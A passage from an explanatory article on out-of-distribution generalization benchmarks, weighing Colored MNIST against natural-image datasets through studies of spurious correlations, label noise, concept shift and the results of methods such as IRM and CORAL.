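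Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) gives a medical example of such a shortcut. A model trained to detect collapsed lungs in X-rays relied on chest tubes, which doctors insert after the diagnosis, so it could miss patients who had not been treated yet.

A positive correlation between accuracy on the training distribution and accuracy on a whole test set can also hide a negative one in part of that test set. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, trained between 710 and 4,200 models per dataset and recorded which test examples each model got right. They then searched for subsets where the correlation was negative. In a chest X-ray dataset, the correlation was 0.86 over all 71,433 test images but −0.60 on a subset of 55,000. They also found such subsets in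 Terra Incognita (1,500 of 6,122 images) and PACS (250 of 3,929).

A search for negative correlations will tend to find some by chance, so the subsets were checked on models that the search had not used. Random subsets kept the positive correlation, and the most frequently misclassified examples showed only a weak one, so difficulty alone doesn't explain the negative correlations. But a negative correlation doesn't identify the feature responsible. The subsets' sizes also suggest that Colored MNIST resembles X-rays more than it resembles PACS.

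Label noise may make the trade-off between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy more common than it appears from clean benchmarks. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, found that noisy data together with nuisance features can be enough to break the positive relationship between the two. Colored MNIST flips a quarter of its labels, which is extreme, but some noise is normal in large datasets.

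Researchers disagree about whether a benchmark should contain this kind of shift. *NICO++* (2023) introduces a large image dataset and counts its low concept shift (the relationship between image and label changes little across environments) as an advantage. By that standard Colored MNIST is a bad benchmark, because the label probabilities for a red 7 change drastically. *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning* supports the opposite view with a theoretical argument that a benchmark reliably tests whether a model has learned causes if the non-causal correlations reverse, or become weak enough, at test. Low concept shift suits a test of whether a model recognizes objects in unfamiliar surroundings, but a reversal is better for testing whether it depends on the surroundings.

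### The case for a controlled failure

Defenders of Colored MNIST can reply that it was meant to test whether a method discards spurious features, not to predict its scores on photographs. If a method can't discard color when color is the only spurious feature and the environments are labeled, there is good reason to doubt the claim that it discards such features, whatever it scores elsewhere. The cause of a failure is also easier to find because the researcher sets every parameter of the data. Kamath and colleagues traced IRMv1's failures at low label noise to specific extra solutions of its penalty, which would have been nearly impossible with photographs.

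The size of IRM's lead on Colored MNIST didn't carry over to natural data, but one of IRM's failures did. When Dranker and colleagues trained on smaller sets of natural sentences, some IRM runs collapsed to a useless representation with near-chance accuracy even on the training data. A heavy penalty causes the same collapse on Colored MNIST.

In the 2020 comparison, CORAL averaged 57.6 percent accuracy on Colored MNIST with test-environment selection, below ERM's 58.5 percent. But with training-environment selection, it had the highest average of the nine methods on the five larger image datasets. Its failure on colored digits refutes the claim that it removes a shortcut like color, but doesn't show that it is useless when the test images merely look different.
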